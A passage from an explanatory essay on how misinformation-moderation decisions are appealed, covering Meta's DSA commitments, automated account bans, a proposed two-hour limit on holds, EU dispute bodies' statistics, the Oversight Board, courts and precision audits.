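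The reviewer also has to know which date to judge by. According to TSPA, platforms can apply the current version of a rule to an old post, which saves them from training staff in past versions. In misinformation cases the facts can change too. At 6 a.m. nobody at the platform could confirm that the levee had broken, but by 9.05 anyone could. A reviewer who asked only whether the hold was reasonable at 6 might still uphold it at noon. Whether to publish should depend on what is known at the time of the appeal, while any penalty should depend on what the author could reasonably have known when posting. If someone posts closing times and officials change them an hour later, the post may have to stay down even though its author did nothing wrong.

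Proving that a claim is true may not be enough to win an internal appeal, which reviews whether the platform followed its own rules. Meta's rule on unverifiable rumours, for example, can cover a claim that turns out to be true, so accuracy does not necessarily show that Meta misapplied the rule. An author who thinks the rule itself is bad has to argue that elsewhere.

### What a successful appeal repairs

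If an appeal succeeds and the platform publishes the post with its original time, followers may find it far down their feeds, below everything posted since. A new time would make the post easier to find, but a warning to "get out now" could then mislead people if the danger has passed. The platform would need to show both times.

The platform should also cancel any strike and any resulting penalties. If the strike reduced the reach of the author's other posts for a month, removing it does not restore the views they lost. A platform can also remove a strike without restoring the post. In Full Fact's case on TikTok, the strike disappeared after a quiz, but the video stayed down.

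Mistakes are harder to correct on appeal when a filter works by matching copies, because it applies one wrong decision to many posts. In 2022 the Oversight Board decided a case about a cartoon of police violence in Colombia, which Meta had wrongly added to a bank of forbidden images. Meta's software then removed copies wherever it found them. Of the 215 users who appealed, 98% won, yet Meta left the cartoon in the bank until the case reached the Board. The rule concerned dangerous organisations, but a database of false claims can fail in the same way if each successful appeal restores only one post and leaves the entry in place to block others.

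The last step is to correct the system that made the error. If the filter matched the post to a database entry, staff can delete or narrow that entry within minutes. A classifier needs new training examples and a new round of tests, so it may repeat the mistake for weeks. Until then, the platform can put the restored post on a list of exceptions, but the filter could still block the same author's next post, such as the volunteer's afternoon post correcting the rumour again.

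Appeals can improve later models. Meta reportedly trained its language models partly on human reviewers' past appeal decisions. If models take over the appeals, human reviewers will no longer produce new decisions to train on. A company that then trained on the models' own decisions would be training the next model to reproduce the previous model's judgments.

### 165 million complaints

In February 2026, two years after the DSA began to apply in full, the European Commission published EU-wide totals. Users had contested 165 million moderation decisions through platforms' internal systems, and platforms had reversed about 30% of them, or nearly 50 million (Pingen, 2026, *Two Years of the Digital Services Act*).

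The totals cover every kind of rule and decisions by people as well as software, so they can't show how often appeals about misinformation succeed. The 30% figure is also not the share of all decisions that were wrong, since few users appeal and those who do are more likely to have a case. But platforms reversed fifty million decisions after reviewing them again, so appeals are a real remedy.

Most of these appeals probably concern rules that the company wrote and can change. Stieffatre's *In Europe, DSA has been used past 2 years* reports that platforms' own terms were the basis for 99% of moderation decisions in the first half of 2025.

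Platforms in the EU receive about 226,000 complaints a day. At five minutes each, having people review them all would take roughly 3,300 full-time staff across all the platforms, before allowing for holidays and sick leave. Disputes about facts would take longer, and reviewers for some languages are hard to find. Even so, this is a manageable number for an industry of this size. The usual argument that no workforce could keep up is convincing for screening uploads, but much less so for appeals.

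### Meta's missing text box

The European Commission's main case about appeals, opened against Meta on 30 April 2024, concerned how little users could say in them. On 24 October 2025 the Commission announced its preliminary view that Facebook and Instagram did not let users challenge moderation decisions effectively (European Commission, *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok and Meta in breach of their transparency obligations*, 2025). According to EUbusiness, this was because users did not appear to be able to explain why they disagreed or to supply evidence. *TikTok, Meta question EU findings of DSA breaches over researchers, user appeals* (Tar, 2025) reports that Meta disputed the findings and said it had already made changes.

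On 30 November 2026 the Commission accepted commitments from Meta, made them legally binding and gave Meta four months to implement them, according to its announcement, *Commission accepts Meta’s commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content*. The case ended without a fine or a final finding that Meta had broken the law. EUbusiness' *Brussels accepts Meta commitments to simplify reporting of illegal content* (2026) reports that users will get a text box to explain their complaint and will be able to attach up to three files. The Brussels Times' *EU forces Meta to streamline challenges to Facebook and Instagram moderation* (2026) reports that other parts of the investigation, including one on deceptive advertisements and disinformation, are continuing.

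For someone accused of spreading a falsehood, this is a substantial improvement. The volunteer will be able to attach a screenshot of the county's website, which would quickly settle the matter if someone looked at it, but it is less clear whether anyone will. Martha Dimitratou runs Repro Uncensored, an organisation that documents online censorship and has recorded more than 700 reports across Europe this year. According to Ströbele Romero (2026), in *Meta bessert oberflächlich nach*, she wants Meta to explain who will examine the evidence and what part automation will play, and she wants the Commission to press for fixed deadlines for lifting wrongful bans. The published commitments include neither the explanation nor the deadlines. The Commission told Ströbele Romero that closing the case did not mean it had found Meta compliant with all the rules on reporting content, and that it could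 open new proceedings.

### When software reviews software

The year's fiercest disputes about appeals have been over bans of whole accounts. None of the bans described here is known to have been for misinformation. Meta's stated reasons included fraud and child exploitation, and it gave some users no specific reason.

Camille Hanson and her husband ran an English-teaching business from Portugal, with nearly a million followers on Facebook and Instagram. In March 2026, Meta told her it had flagged the accounts for deletion under its rules on fraud and deception. She appealed, and a week later Meta refused, writing, "You cannot request another review of this decision." *Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* (Constantin, 2026) recounts the case, drawing on reporting by *The New York Times*, and describes the rejection as automated. If that is right and no staff supervised it, the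 decision would have broken Article 20, because the Hansons were in the EU.

By July more than 60,000 users had signed a petition asking Meta to explain its bans and let a person review appeals. The Oversight Board's *Public Comments Portal* records similar requests, including for guaranteed human review before a permanent ban. *Meta Wrongfully Disabling Accounts with No Human Customer Support*, a petition on Change.org, warns supporters about fraudsters who offer to restore accounts for money, which people pay when they can't seem to reach anyone through official channels.

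In March Meta promised that people would still make the final decision on appeals against disabled accounts. The promise did not cover appeals over single posts, where most disputes about misinformation would arise. Users' experiences suggest that even this promise is hard to rely on. Fran Soza Martínez, a journalist in Berlin, clicked the link to appeal and read that Meta was already reviewing his documents, although he had submitted none. The founder of PRAZZLE Arts, an artists' platform run from Hamburg, paid for a subscription that advertises access to human support, reached a person once, and got no help. Ströbele Romero (2026), who describes both cases in *Metas Willkür unterworfen*, asked Meta whether it guarantees human oversight of appeals and got no answer to that question.

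Meta says in its defence that its new tools make 13% fewer mistakes than human staff and catch 10% more violations. Its spokesman Daniel Roberts also pointed out that older tools had banned the five accounts that the *Times* asked about, which is a fair reason not to blame the new models for those bans. But higher accuracy doesn't answer the petition, because a reviewer can be more accurate overall and still be bad at finding its own mistakes.

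Appeals correct more errors when the second reviewer makes mistakes on different posts from the first. As an invented example, suppose a model wrongly blocks 87 posts where human staff would have wrongly blocked 100, and all 87 authors appeal. If the same model reviews the same information, it will probably reach the same answers, and close to 87 posts will stay blocked. If people review the appeals and get a third of these difficult cases wrong, 29 will stay blocked. A different model, or the same model given the author's explanation and a fresh web search, could also catch some of the errors, but two models trained on similar data are likely to make many of the same mistakes.

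Reinstatement did not always last. Constantin mentions an influencer whom Meta restored, banned again days later for copyright, and restored once more. Athenia Rodney's group, JuneteenthNY, lost its accounts over alleged child exploitation material after hackers had seized them. She sent identity documents, complained to a federal agency and wrote to Meta employees on LinkedIn, but nothing worked until the *Times* intervened. TSPA notes that platforms commonly recheck a decision once it attracts press attention, and that contacting employees directly rarely helps. Harrison Dupré reports that some Meta staff told the *Guardian* that mistakes are now harder for users to fix. On 14 October, federal prosecutors in Brazil opened an inquiry into account takedowns, and they sued Meta a week later, according to Wallace.

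There is still a good case for using software in appeals, because it can answer at any hour and may be the only reviewer available in a small language. Meta says its newer systems cover the languages of 98% of people online, compared with around 80 languages before, although the staff who spoke to the *Guardian* said the systems struggle with nuance outside English. TSPA's account of current practice suggests that companies are cautious, often limiting automation in appeals to setting priorities, deciding low-impact cases and turning away people who have abused the system.

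A platform could reasonably let software restore a post at once but leave every rejection of an appeal to a person. If the model classifies the post as acceptable after processing the volunteer's explanation, nobody gains from making the volunteer wait. As worded, Article 20 requires staff to supervise both restorations and rejections, so a person would have to review the automatic restorations afterwards.

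### What people want from an appeal

*At the End of the Day Facebook Does What It Wants* (Vaccaro, Sandvig and Karahalios, 2020) reports a large online experiment on whether the design of an appeal changes how people feel about an automated decision. The researchers compared several forms of appeal with having no appeal, and measured whether participants saw the decision as fair, the system as accountable and trustworthy, and themselves as having some control. To their surprise, none of the designs did better than no appeal on any of these measures.

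The text of the appeals helps explain this. Participants disputed the particular decision, but also objected to moderation itself, the use of automation, and inconsistent enforcement. An appeal form can't do much about the last three. TSPA reports that users in experiments and focus groups often want to give more context, but longer forms put many of them off because they doubt anyone will listen.

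Later studies asked people what they would prefer. In *What's the Appeal?* (2022), Lyons and colleagues had participants choose between ways of reviewing an algorithm's decision. They preferred review by a person, a chance to take part, and a quick result. For *Contestability for Content Moderation* (2021), Vaccaro and colleagues ran design workshops with people from communities that had had trouble with moderation. They wanted more say in how platforms make decisions, better communication, and more compassion.

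These preferences are consistent with the experiment, because people can want a human reviewer and still distrust a company that provides one. None of the three studies measured whether appeals corrected more errors, which is what matters most for a misinformation filter. Meta's text box may be worth having even if it leaves users as annoyed as before, because it lets them tell a reviewer that a sentence in their post was a quotation.

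### When a correct reversal comes too late

A post blocked before publication has had no readers, so the value of a successful appeal depends on how much the post still matters when the platform releases it. The table is based on the assumption that every appeal succeeds.

| Accurate post | Released after 2 hours | After a day | After a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Levee warning, posted at 6 a.m. | May help people who have not yet left | Evidence of what happened | Evidence of what happened |
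| Correction of polling hours, posted at 11.42 a.m. | More than six hours of voting remain | No use to voters | No use to voters |
| Guide to repairing bicycles | Almost full value | Almost full value | Almost full value |

A platform could report that it corrected all three errors and count each as one successful appeal. Its statistics would then show no difference between the resident's appeal and the cyclist's.

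Ballweber (2026), in *Unrühmliche Unternehmensgeschichte*, makes the same point about the No Kings suspension: when a movement needs to mobilise people at a particular time, even a short block can decide whether an action succeeds. The Hansons waited a week before their appeal was refused. In spring 2020, half of the appeals to YouTube succeeded, but the company had warned users to expect delays.

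Platforms rank appeals by importance, but the usual ranking works against urgent posts. As TSPA explains, an appeal normally restores harmless content, so companies assume that leaving it in the queue is unlikely to cause physical harm. That is true of nearly every appeal, but not of one over a blocked evacuation warning, which the platform can't pick out of the queue unless the user can mark it as urgent. Many people would mark theirs, so a platform could limit each account to a few urgent requests a year and withdraw the option from people who misuse it.

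### A two-hour limit on holds

Another solution is to put a clock on the platform instead of the author. Suppose that a filter may hold a suspicious post, but the post goes public automatically after two hours unless a person has confirmed the block. It would work like this:

1. The filter holds the post and tells the author which claim it doubts, what evidence it has, and when the hold will end.
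2. The author can reply with an explanation or a file, or edit the post.
3. A reviewer sees the whole post, the evidence and the reply. To block the post, the reviewer has to record a reason. Otherwise the reviewer releases it.
4. If nobody decides in time, the software publishes the post, perhaps with a label saying that the claim is unconfirmed.
5. The author of a confirmed block can still appeal, to a different reviewer.

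The scheme would exclude known images of child sexual abuse, since the platform has already identified them and would gain nothing from reviewing them again.

With the time limit, the author no longer has to start the process or wait for the platform to act. The gain for the levee video is modest. The time limit would release it at 8 a.m., while a platform that held it until officials confirmed the breach would release it just after 9. The neighbours would still not see it for the first two hours.

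The filter from the earlier example, which screens a million posts a day, would hold 18,900 of them, of which 9,000 are false and 9,900 accurate. That is almost 790 an hour. If each review takes five minutes, the platform would need at least 66 reviewers on duty at all times to keep up.

Suppose the number of posts triples on polling day, with the same mix of true and false. The reviewers still handle about 790 posts an hour, so about 1,570 an hour reach the limit and go public unreviewed. Around 750 of those are false. The design's most serious weakness is that it fails when false posts are most dangerous. Someone could cause this failure on purpose by flooding the queue with suspicious posts so that a particular lie gets through.

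Keeping unreviewed posts blocked would also do harm, because about 820 accurate ones an hour would stay hidden. Automatic publication is clearly better when wrongly blocking a post is nine times as bad as letting a false one through. If the emergency makes false posts nine times as harmful as usual and doesn't change the value of accurate ones, the two defaults are almost equally good.

When reviewers are overloaded and always take the oldest post first, the queue grows until they reach each post just before its time limit. Every author then waits nearly two hours, even those whose posts a reviewer could have cleared at a glance. Sorting by urgency would help, as would letting software release a post early when new evidence supports it.

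The two-hour limit is also arbitrary. If the volunteer posts the correction at 6.30 p.m., the hold could last until 8.30, half an hour after the polls close. The limit should therefore shrink as the event approaches. The same delay can make a false post harmless, so a platform could come to rely on holds to suppress election posts, true and false, without ever ruling on them.

Human reviewers are the remaining weak point. A reviewer with five minutes, an official-looking verdict on the screen and a manager worried about bad press may confirm almost everything the filter flags. A company could also avoid the time limit on reviews by raising its filter's stated confidence and calling each action a block rather than a hold. Meta promised Brazil's presidential campaigns reviews within two hours, but a limit for everyone would work only if the platform held far fewer posts. That reduction might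 be the limit's most useful effect. If the number of reviewers were fixed and posts were published unless reviewed in time, the company would have a reason to hold only the posts it most wanted checked.

### Who should have to prove the facts

An automatic release also determines who bears the burden of proof, meaning who loses when nobody knows the truth. If a dispute can't be resolved, the post is published when the platform bears that burden and stays blocked when the author does.

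In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the U.S. Supreme Court imposed both a time limit and the burden of proof on state censors who had to approve films before anyone could show them. It held that the censor must prove that a film is unprotected by the First Amendment and must, within a specified brief period, either license it or go to court. The ruling binds governments, not companies, but its reasoning carries over fairly well to platforms, because a censor who can keep material blocked by delaying has no reason to decide quickly.

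Under Article 20 of the EU's Digital Services Act, a platform has to reverse its decision when a complaint contains sufficient grounds, so the author has to supply those grounds first. This is tolerable when the notice identifies the disputed claim. If the notice gives only "misinformation" as the reason, the author has to prove that the entire post is true without knowing which part the platform doubts.

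The cost rule for thresholds gives a more exact answer. Under the 90% threshold from the earlier example, a reviewer who thinks a claim is equally likely to be true or false should release the post. But if a supposed cure could kill people who try it, missing a false post might be nine times as bad as blocking an accurate one. Any chance above 10% that the claim was false would then justify a block. In that case the person promoting the cure should bear the burden of proof, because they can be expected to have some evidence that it works and usually lose little by waiting.

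The strongest objection to putting the burden of proof on platforms is that lies are easier to invent than to disprove. Nobody can quickly show that a politician did not meet a donor in a hotel last year. If each such claim stayed up until someone refuted it, a determined liar could post new ones faster than anyone could refute them. But if platforms blocked each claim until someone proved it, they would also suppress a whistleblower's true account of the same meeting, and the politician would have good reason not to confirm it.

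The platform and the author also hold different evidence. The platform should present its evidence first, because it knows which claim it matched and what it found. The author can then supply what only the author has, such as the original recording or the place where it was made. If the claim is still unresolved, labelling it as unconfirmed is more accurate than blocking the post or publishing it without comment. At 6 a.m., neither the resident nor the platform can prove whether the levee has failed, but neighbours who see the labelled post could look outside and check.

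## Review by bodies outside the platform

A user in the EU who disputes a platform's decision can take it to an out-of-court dispute body, after an internal appeal or instead of one. National regulators certify these bodies under Article 21 of the DSA. Eder, Russo and colleagues (2026), in *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement*, count nine in eight countries. Eder and Russo work for one of the nine, User Rights in Berlin, and their co-authors work for Tremau, which sells moderation software and advice, so all of them have some interest in the system's success.

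### From complaint to decision

Individuals and organisations can complain if a platform restricted their post or left up a post they reported. Platforms cover the costs, and users normally pay nothing, though Hungary's body charges a small filing fee.

The body with the largest published caseload is Appeals Centre Europe, a non-profit in Dublin, which charges the platform a fee for each dispute it decides. It began with a one-off grant from the trust that funds Meta's Oversight Board, but insists that it is independent of Meta, according to RTÉ's *Increase in complaints to Dublin-based social media appeals body*. Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* for April 2025 to March 2026 describes its procedure:

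1. The user fills in a form, in one of seven languages.
2. Staff check that the dispute is one they cover. They don't handle claims that a post is illegal, for example.
3. They ask the platform for the post.
4. Reviewers decide whether the platform followed its own rules, which they interpret with reference to human rights.
5. If the platform hasn't sent the post within 30 days, the centre may issue a default decision in the user's favour.

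Because the reviewers apply the platform's rules, an author could prove that a post was accurate and still lose, just as in an internal appeal.

The DSA requires platforms to engage with these bodies in good faith, and Appeals Centre Europe takes this to include sending the disputed post. In the centre's first ten months, YouTube sent it nothing. A YouTube spokesperson said the centre lacked the privacy safeguards needed for sharing user data, The Sun Malaysia reported. The two have since signed a data-sharing agreement and YouTube has sent its first posts, though it still says the DSA doesn't cover comments.

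When a platform doesn't send reviewers the disputed post, the problem is bigger if a filter blocked the post before publication, because it has no public link. If a user complains about a post that is still up, the reviewers can open the link themselves. A user who tried to post a blocked video may still have it, but the reviewers would need the platform to confirm that it is the same file, for instance by comparing hashes.

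The final decision doesn't bind the platform, but it can still lead the platform to restore a post. In December 2025 a Czech photographer complained that Facebook had removed an artistic nude in which the photographer had blurred the nipples, as Meta's rules require. The centre overturned the removal, and Meta restored the photo in March 2026.

Platforms have some reason to follow outside bodies' decisions even when they don't have to. The DSA requires them to publish the share of these decisions that they implement, and it lists implementing the decisions as one way a very large platform can reduce the risks it creates. Eder and colleagues add that a company can learn from a well-reasoned decision where its rules or thresholds are going wrong.

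### A year of disputes

Appeals Centre Europe received more than 24,000 disputes in the 12 months to March 2026. About 12,400 of them were eligible, and the centre made over 10,200 decisions. Based on Pingen's totals, users in the EU file about 24,000 internal complaints in under three hours.

The decisions took 65 days on average, which is within the DSA's 90-day limit but far too slow for a flood warning or a correction about today's polling hours. Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2025), which covers November 2024 to August 2025, had given an average of 19 days for disputes received in August. That figure was probably too low, since staff had not yet decided many of that month's disputes and the average would have left out the slow ones.

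In 72% of the decisions, the platform sent the reviewers no content, so the user won by default. The table covers the rest, in which reviewers saw the post.

| Type of dispute | Decisions after seeing the content | Share overturned |
|---|---|---|
| All | 2,907 | 59% |
| Accounts suspended | fewer than 150 | 35% |
| Posts removed | nearly 600 | 52% |
| Posts left up | over 2,100 | 63% |
| Hate speech left up | 1,433 | 70% |
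| Misinformation removed | 12 | 0% |
| Misinformation left up | 310 | 31% |

Most of the default decisions concerned suspended accounts. The centre had over 5,000 eligible disputes about these accounts and asked the platforms for the last post that had supposedly broken the rules. Sometimes the platform said it couldn't find the post, and sometimes it sent only the biography from the user's profile. The centre says it hears every week from frustrated users who have won by default.

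### Twelve removals for misinformation

Misinformation was among the five subjects users disputed most, but very few of the reviewed cases help show how often platforms wrongly remove accurate posts. For every misinformation removal they examined, the reviewers examined about 26 posts that someone wanted taken down.

The centre upheld all 12 misinformation removals. The chart labels the result only "12 (100%)", without showing whether the removals were upheld or overturned, but its categories are ordered from most to least overturned, and misinformation comes last. The centre also reports that it overturned removals most often for restricted goods, at 65%, which would be false if it had overturned every misinformation removal.

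Upholding twelve removals out of twelve does not rule out a substantial error rate. If reviewers would find a fraction w of such removals wrongful, the chance that they would find 12 random ones all justified is (1 − w)¹². That chance is 28% if w is 10%, and about 7% if w is 20%. The result is therefore compatible with a platform that gets one misinformation removal in ten wrong, and perhaps even one in five. It is much harder to reconcile with the 52% overturn rate for removals in general, which would produce 12 upheld decisions in a row less than once in 6,000 tries.

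The 12 cases are weaker evidence than their number suggests, because they weren't a random sample. Several could have come from the same author. Platforms had sent the centre the post in only about a third of the disputes over removals, and may have been more likely to do so when they were confident of winning. The centre doesn't report whether software made the 12 removal decisions, or whether anyone saw the posts before they were removed.

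So few cases arrived partly because authors can't dispute a block they don't know about. Until March 2026 the centre also didn't accept disputes about warning screens or reduced reach, which are among the milder measures that platforms often use against misinformation. It now does, so its next report may include more about them.

The 310 decisions on misinformation left up are a better sample. Reviewers agreed with the platform in 214 of them and disagreed in 96. In the centre's first report, they had agreed with Facebook in all six such cases. Agreement doesn't mean the posts were accurate, because Meta removes only three kinds of misinformation. A post can be plainly false and still comply with its rules, and someone who reports it will lose the dispute. Hate speech rules are broader, which may partly explain why reviewers overturned hate speech decisions more than twice as often.

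One successful complaint concerned a TikTok video of a newsreader talking about Russia launching missiles at Ukraine. Someone had added an artificial voice and matched the newsreader's lips to it. International Media Support, a non-profit that helps develop news media, reported the video as misinformation, and the reviewers found that it broke TikTok's rules on AI-generated content. The video was still online in mid-April, weeks after the complaint.

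### Why users win so often

User Rights found the platform's original decision unjustified in 84.4% of the proceedings it concluded in 2025, and in 72.1% of those where it examined the merits. Much of the gap comes from platforms not supplying information. In disputes over restricted content where the platform should have supplied the post, 66% of the decisions were based on its failure to do so, and nearly all of those favored the complainant. Such default decisions have a larger effect at Appeals Centre Europe, where users won 88% of all decisions but only 59% of those in which reviewers saw the content.

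A default decision shows that the platform didn't cooperate but is no evidence that it misjudged the post, so the lower figures are the better measure of how often platforms are wrong. It is unclear why User Rights still overturned more than Appeals Centre Europe. User Rights' reviewers may be stricter, or the users who chose it may have had stronger cases.

The lower figures are still far above the error rate for moderation as a whole, because people who complain are not typical of everyone whose posts are removed. Suppose a platform removes a million posts and 10% of the removals are wrongful. If one in 100 of the wronged authors complains, and one in 1,000 of the others, a dispute body receives 1,000 justified complaints and 900 unjustified ones. It will overturn 53% of the removals it reviews, although the platform was right about 90% of the posts it removed. These numbers are invented,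 but they show that an overturn rate of 52% can occur even when the error rate is fairly low.

Organised complainants also affect the totals. Three groups that monitor hate speech, in Slovakia, Poland and Belgium, submitted over 1,000 of the disputes that Appeals Centre Europe reviewed, about a third of the total. They were looking for violations that platforms had missed, and the centre agreed with them 68% of the time. No comparable group seems to be collecting accurate posts that misinformation filters have blocked, and such posts would be much harder to find.

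Platforms can also correct a decision once they learn of the dispute, before the body rules. At User Rights, 35.8% of completed cases ended this way, but the share ranged from over half at one platform to about 2% at another. If a platform quickly corrects its most obvious mistakes, only the harder disputes will reach full review, and its overturn rate may understate how often its original decisions were wrong.

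Finally, people have to know the bodies exist. The DSA requires platforms to mention them in statements of reasons, but in August 2025 Appeals Centre Europe found that Facebook and Instagram mentioned them only on a help page and in the appeals process. TikTok mentioned them to users whose reports it had rejected, but in small grey type at the bottom of the screen. In a survey that month, 36% of the centre's complainants said they had heard of it from a platform. Authors who don't read help pages, or who never received a notice, are probably missing from all of these statistics.

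### Do platforms carry out the decisions?

User Rights measures this in two ways. One is the share of cases in which the platform ended up treating the post as the body recommended, which was 64.9% overall, close to 90% at TikTok and about 13% on Meta's platforms. This share includes early corrections and cases in which the body agreed with the platform and no action was needed, so it doesn't measure compliance alone, though it is often read that way. If a body upheld half of a platform's decisions, the platform would score 50% even if it ignored every ruling against it.

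Complainants got what they wanted 69% of the time at TikTok, 53% at LinkedIn and under 7% on Meta's platforms.

According to Appeals Centre Europe's first report, Meta had implemented about 100 overturned decisions, or about half of those on which it had replied. By the end of August 2025 the centre had overturned roughly 1,000 Meta decisions, counting defaults, so Meta had confirmed acting on about a tenth of them. Many of the rest were only weeks old, and Meta may have acted on some later.

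TikTok looks much worse at the centre than at User Rights. The centre had overturned nearly 170 of TikTok's decisions, and TikTok had replied in 20 of those cases and implemented the centre's decision in 10. The two bodies may have received very different complaints, and User Rights has a standard way of asking platforms what they did. A platform's record at one body is therefore a poor guide to what a user can expect at another.

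The centre's later report gives no overall rate because platforms still don't consistently tell the centre what they have done. The centre sent them more than 1,000 decisions on the three monitoring groups' complaints and knows of only a handful that they implemented.

Some of the obstacles are administrative. HateAid (2025), a German organisation that supports people facing abuse online, found that incomplete feedback and missing reference numbers made it nearly impossible for users to follow up on decisions. Austria's dispute body had trouble getting cooperation in about 44% of admissible cases because a platform's registration process was complicated. The European Parliament's *Enforcement of the Digital Services Act (DSA)* (2026), a written question to the Commission, asks whether it will set minimum standards for dispute bodies, including on time limits and implementation. Platforms,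 dispute bodies and regulators have been discussing recommended practices with the Commission this year.

### What the Oversight Board can change

A dispute body can recommend restoring a post, but the filter may still block the next one like it. The Oversight Board looks for cases that point to wider faults and asks Meta how the system involved works. Meta must follow the Board's rulings on individual posts but not its wider recommendations. The Board also takes cases from outside the EU, where authors have no right to go to an Article 21 body.

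One of the Oversight Board's earliest cases concerned an Instagram picture from Brazil showing the symptoms of breast cancer. A nudity classifier removed it even though "Breast Cancer" appeared at the top in Portuguese. The Board advised Meta to get better at detecting text on images, and Meta introduced changes in July 2021. In 30 days in early 2023, these changes helped send to human review 2,500 items that Meta's software would previously have removed, which a decision about the single picture could not have done.

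The Board also persuaded Meta to let people say in an appeal what their post was for. In February 2024, Meta received more than seven million appeals against removals for hate speech, and users added this context in eight out of ten. A third of those users said they had been joking, and a fifth said they wanted to raise awareness. The figures don't measure how often the context changed the result, but a similar option for people correcting a false claim would suit the election volunteer well.

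The Board's findings on emergencies are the most relevant to where to set a threshold. After the Hamas attack of October 2023, Meta temporarily lowered the thresholds at which its software removed posts from Israel and Gaza under its rules on violence, hate speech and bullying, none of which was a misinformation rule. The Board found that Meta missed fewer violations as a result but removed a great deal of acceptable content. In one case, Meta's software removed a video of a strike at Al-Shifa Hospital and then rejected the user's appeal, both on the basis of a classifier score and without human review.

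Meta restored another video, which showed Hamas kidnapping hostages, but added a warning screen and stopped recommending it to other users. The Board questioned whether Meta should limit the reach of posts that draw attention to human rights abuses. It also criticised Meta for demoting posts without explanation.

The Board can also look for patterns across appeals. In the case of the Colombian cartoon that Meta wrongly added to its image bank, it held that so many successful appeals should have prompted Meta to review the entry. A company could apply a similar rule to a database of false claims, suspending an entry after several successful appeals until someone has checked it.

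On misinformation, the Board has shown some preference for labels over removal. It considered a video of President Joe Biden placing a sticker on his granddaughter, which someone had looped so that he seemed to touch her inappropriately. The edit was simple and used no AI. The Board concluded that rules should depend on the risk of misleading viewers rather than on the technology used, and that a label can sometimes prevent the harm while interfering less than removal. Meta then announced that it would label a wider range of altered media.

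In the second half of 2025, the Board agreed to give Meta a policy opinion on expanding Community Notes beyond the United States. According to Turner, the opinion was to advise Meta on which factors to consider in each country and how to weigh them. A body that only hears disputes about single posts could not answer this, yet Meta's choice could affect far more posts than any ruling. If notes replaced fact-checkers abroad, as they did in the United States, filters that match posts to checked claims would also have fewer new verdicts to use.

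By the end of 2025 Meta had responded to 326 of the Board's recommendations. A response can be a refusal, and Meta's published progress list shows that Meta may carry out even an accepted recommendation only partly. The Board covers only Meta's platforms and can hear very few cases, so it helps most authors through changes that prevent future mistakes.

### What courts add

A court can order a platform to restore a post and penalise it for refusing. Brazil's electoral court, for example, fined Meta for failing to comply with its orders. A court can usually also demand evidence, such as the post's score and the threshold in force that day. It can rule that the platform's policy itself is unlawful, whereas Appeals Centre Europe has to start from the policy as written.

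A user who goes to a dispute body can still sue, but a lawsuit takes time and money, as Appeals Centre Europe points out. The cost is hard to justify for a single post, because a user who lost no income has little to claim, and a lawyer could easily charge more than a blocked video would ever have earned.

Outside review is slow even for people with good lawyers. Lula's campaign waited five days for the first order against Meta, with a presidential election approaching. The resident at the levee, who needed a decision within minutes, could not have waited that long.

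A dispute body can help authors decide whether to sue if their posts still matter months later. Eder and colleagues argue that a well-reasoned decision in a user's favour may encourage them to sue, and one against them may spare them a hopeless case. This works only if the reviewers have seen the post. A default decision doesn't assess whether the platform was right, so an author who takes one to court still has to argue the whole case.

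## Measuring and monitoring wrongful removals

Appeal reviewers, dispute bodies and courts deal only with removals that somebody contests. To learn how often a filter is wrong, a platform also has to check removals that nobody contested. The standard method is an audit, in which staff review a random sample of removed posts.

### Auditing a random sample

Suppose auditors draw 1,000 removed posts and find that 910 of them broke the rule. The estimated precision, or share of removals that were justified, is 91%. A different sample would have given a slightly different answer, so auditors report a range. For a share p measured on n posts, the usual 95% confidence interval is roughly

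p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n),

which here gives 89.2% to 92.8%. If auditors repeated the exercise many times, about 95 in 100 of their ranges would contain the true value. Halving the width of the range takes four times as many posts.

The sample has to come from all removals, including posts that a filter blocked before publication. A company that logs these posts separately could easily leave them out.

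Meta's *Precision* (2025) describes an audit in which people label samples of content removed from Facebook and Instagram. Meta reports the result with a 95% range. Sometimes two people label the same item, and if they disagree, a third decides. The audit covers most removals under Meta's rules, but not yet all, and includes mistakes by both human reviewers and software.

Meta also estimates the number of wrongful removals. *False Positive Volume* (2025) explains that the company measures precision separately for each type of violation, uses it to estimate how many removals of that type were wrong, and adds up the results. Meta calculates each type separately because the volumes differ widely. On Facebook, spam accounts for hundreds of millions of removals a quarter, and violence and incitement for fewer than 10 million.

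A platform's overall precision, the share of its removals that are correct, can be high even when one of its filters is very poor. As an invented example, suppose a platform removes 200 million posts as spam with 95% precision and 1 million as misinformation with 60% precision. Its overall precision is 94.8%, although four in ten of its misinformation removals are wrong.

If a category has too few samples, Meta uses the precision of the next broader group. For misinformation in a language such as Tigrinya, the figure could be based mostly on other languages or other rules.

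### One removal in ten, or one post in a thousand

Meta first published its worldwide precision for the third quarter of 2025, reporting above 90% on Facebook and above 87% on Instagram. Meta says precision averaged about 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram at the end of the first half of 2026. These figures combine all types of violation.

In the 2025 report, Meta said that about one in ten of its removals was wrong and that it had wrongly removed less than 0.1% of everything people posted. These are the same mistakes divided by different totals. For example, if people publish 100,000 posts and the platform removes 1,000, of which 100 were acceptable, then 10% of removals were wrong and 0.1% of all posts were wrongly removed.

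| Question | Calculation | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| How often is a removal wrong? | 100 of 1,000 removals | 10% |
| How often does the platform wrongly remove a post? | 100 of 100,000 posts | 0.1% |

The 10% figure is the better guide to how far to trust a removal. The 0.1% figure describes the risk to an average post, but that average includes many posts, such as holiday photos, that no filter would flag. A volunteer who corrects voting rumours every day faces a much higher risk. The 0.1% would also fall to 0.05% if people posted twice as much and the platform made the same number of mistakes.

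Nightingale's *Meta touts reduction in policy enforcement mistakes* gives Meta's totals for that quarter as more than 36.5 million wrongful removals on Facebook and 16.2 million on Instagram, or about 570,000 a day across both platforms.

Quarterly averages can also hide a short failure. Late in 2025 a bug more than doubled the number of false positives for what Meta called "a very brief period". Meta did not say how long the period lasted or which posts the bug affected. If it lasted two days, and mistakes otherwise continued at the previous quarter's rate, Meta would have wrongly removed about 1.1 million extra items, raising the quarter's total of wrongful removals by only about 2%.

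None of these figures shows what share of Meta's misinformation removals are correct. Meta also doesn't publish the share of views that go to misinformation. In May 2026, Meta (2026) told a committee of the British Parliament that it could not provide such figures in the way it does for bullying. It pointed instead to its removal of 1.1 billion fake accounts from Facebook in the last quarter of 2025. Fake accounts can spread falsehoods, but counting them doesn't measure how much misinformation people see or how many accurate posts Meta removes.

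### Do Meta's newer models make fewer mistakes?

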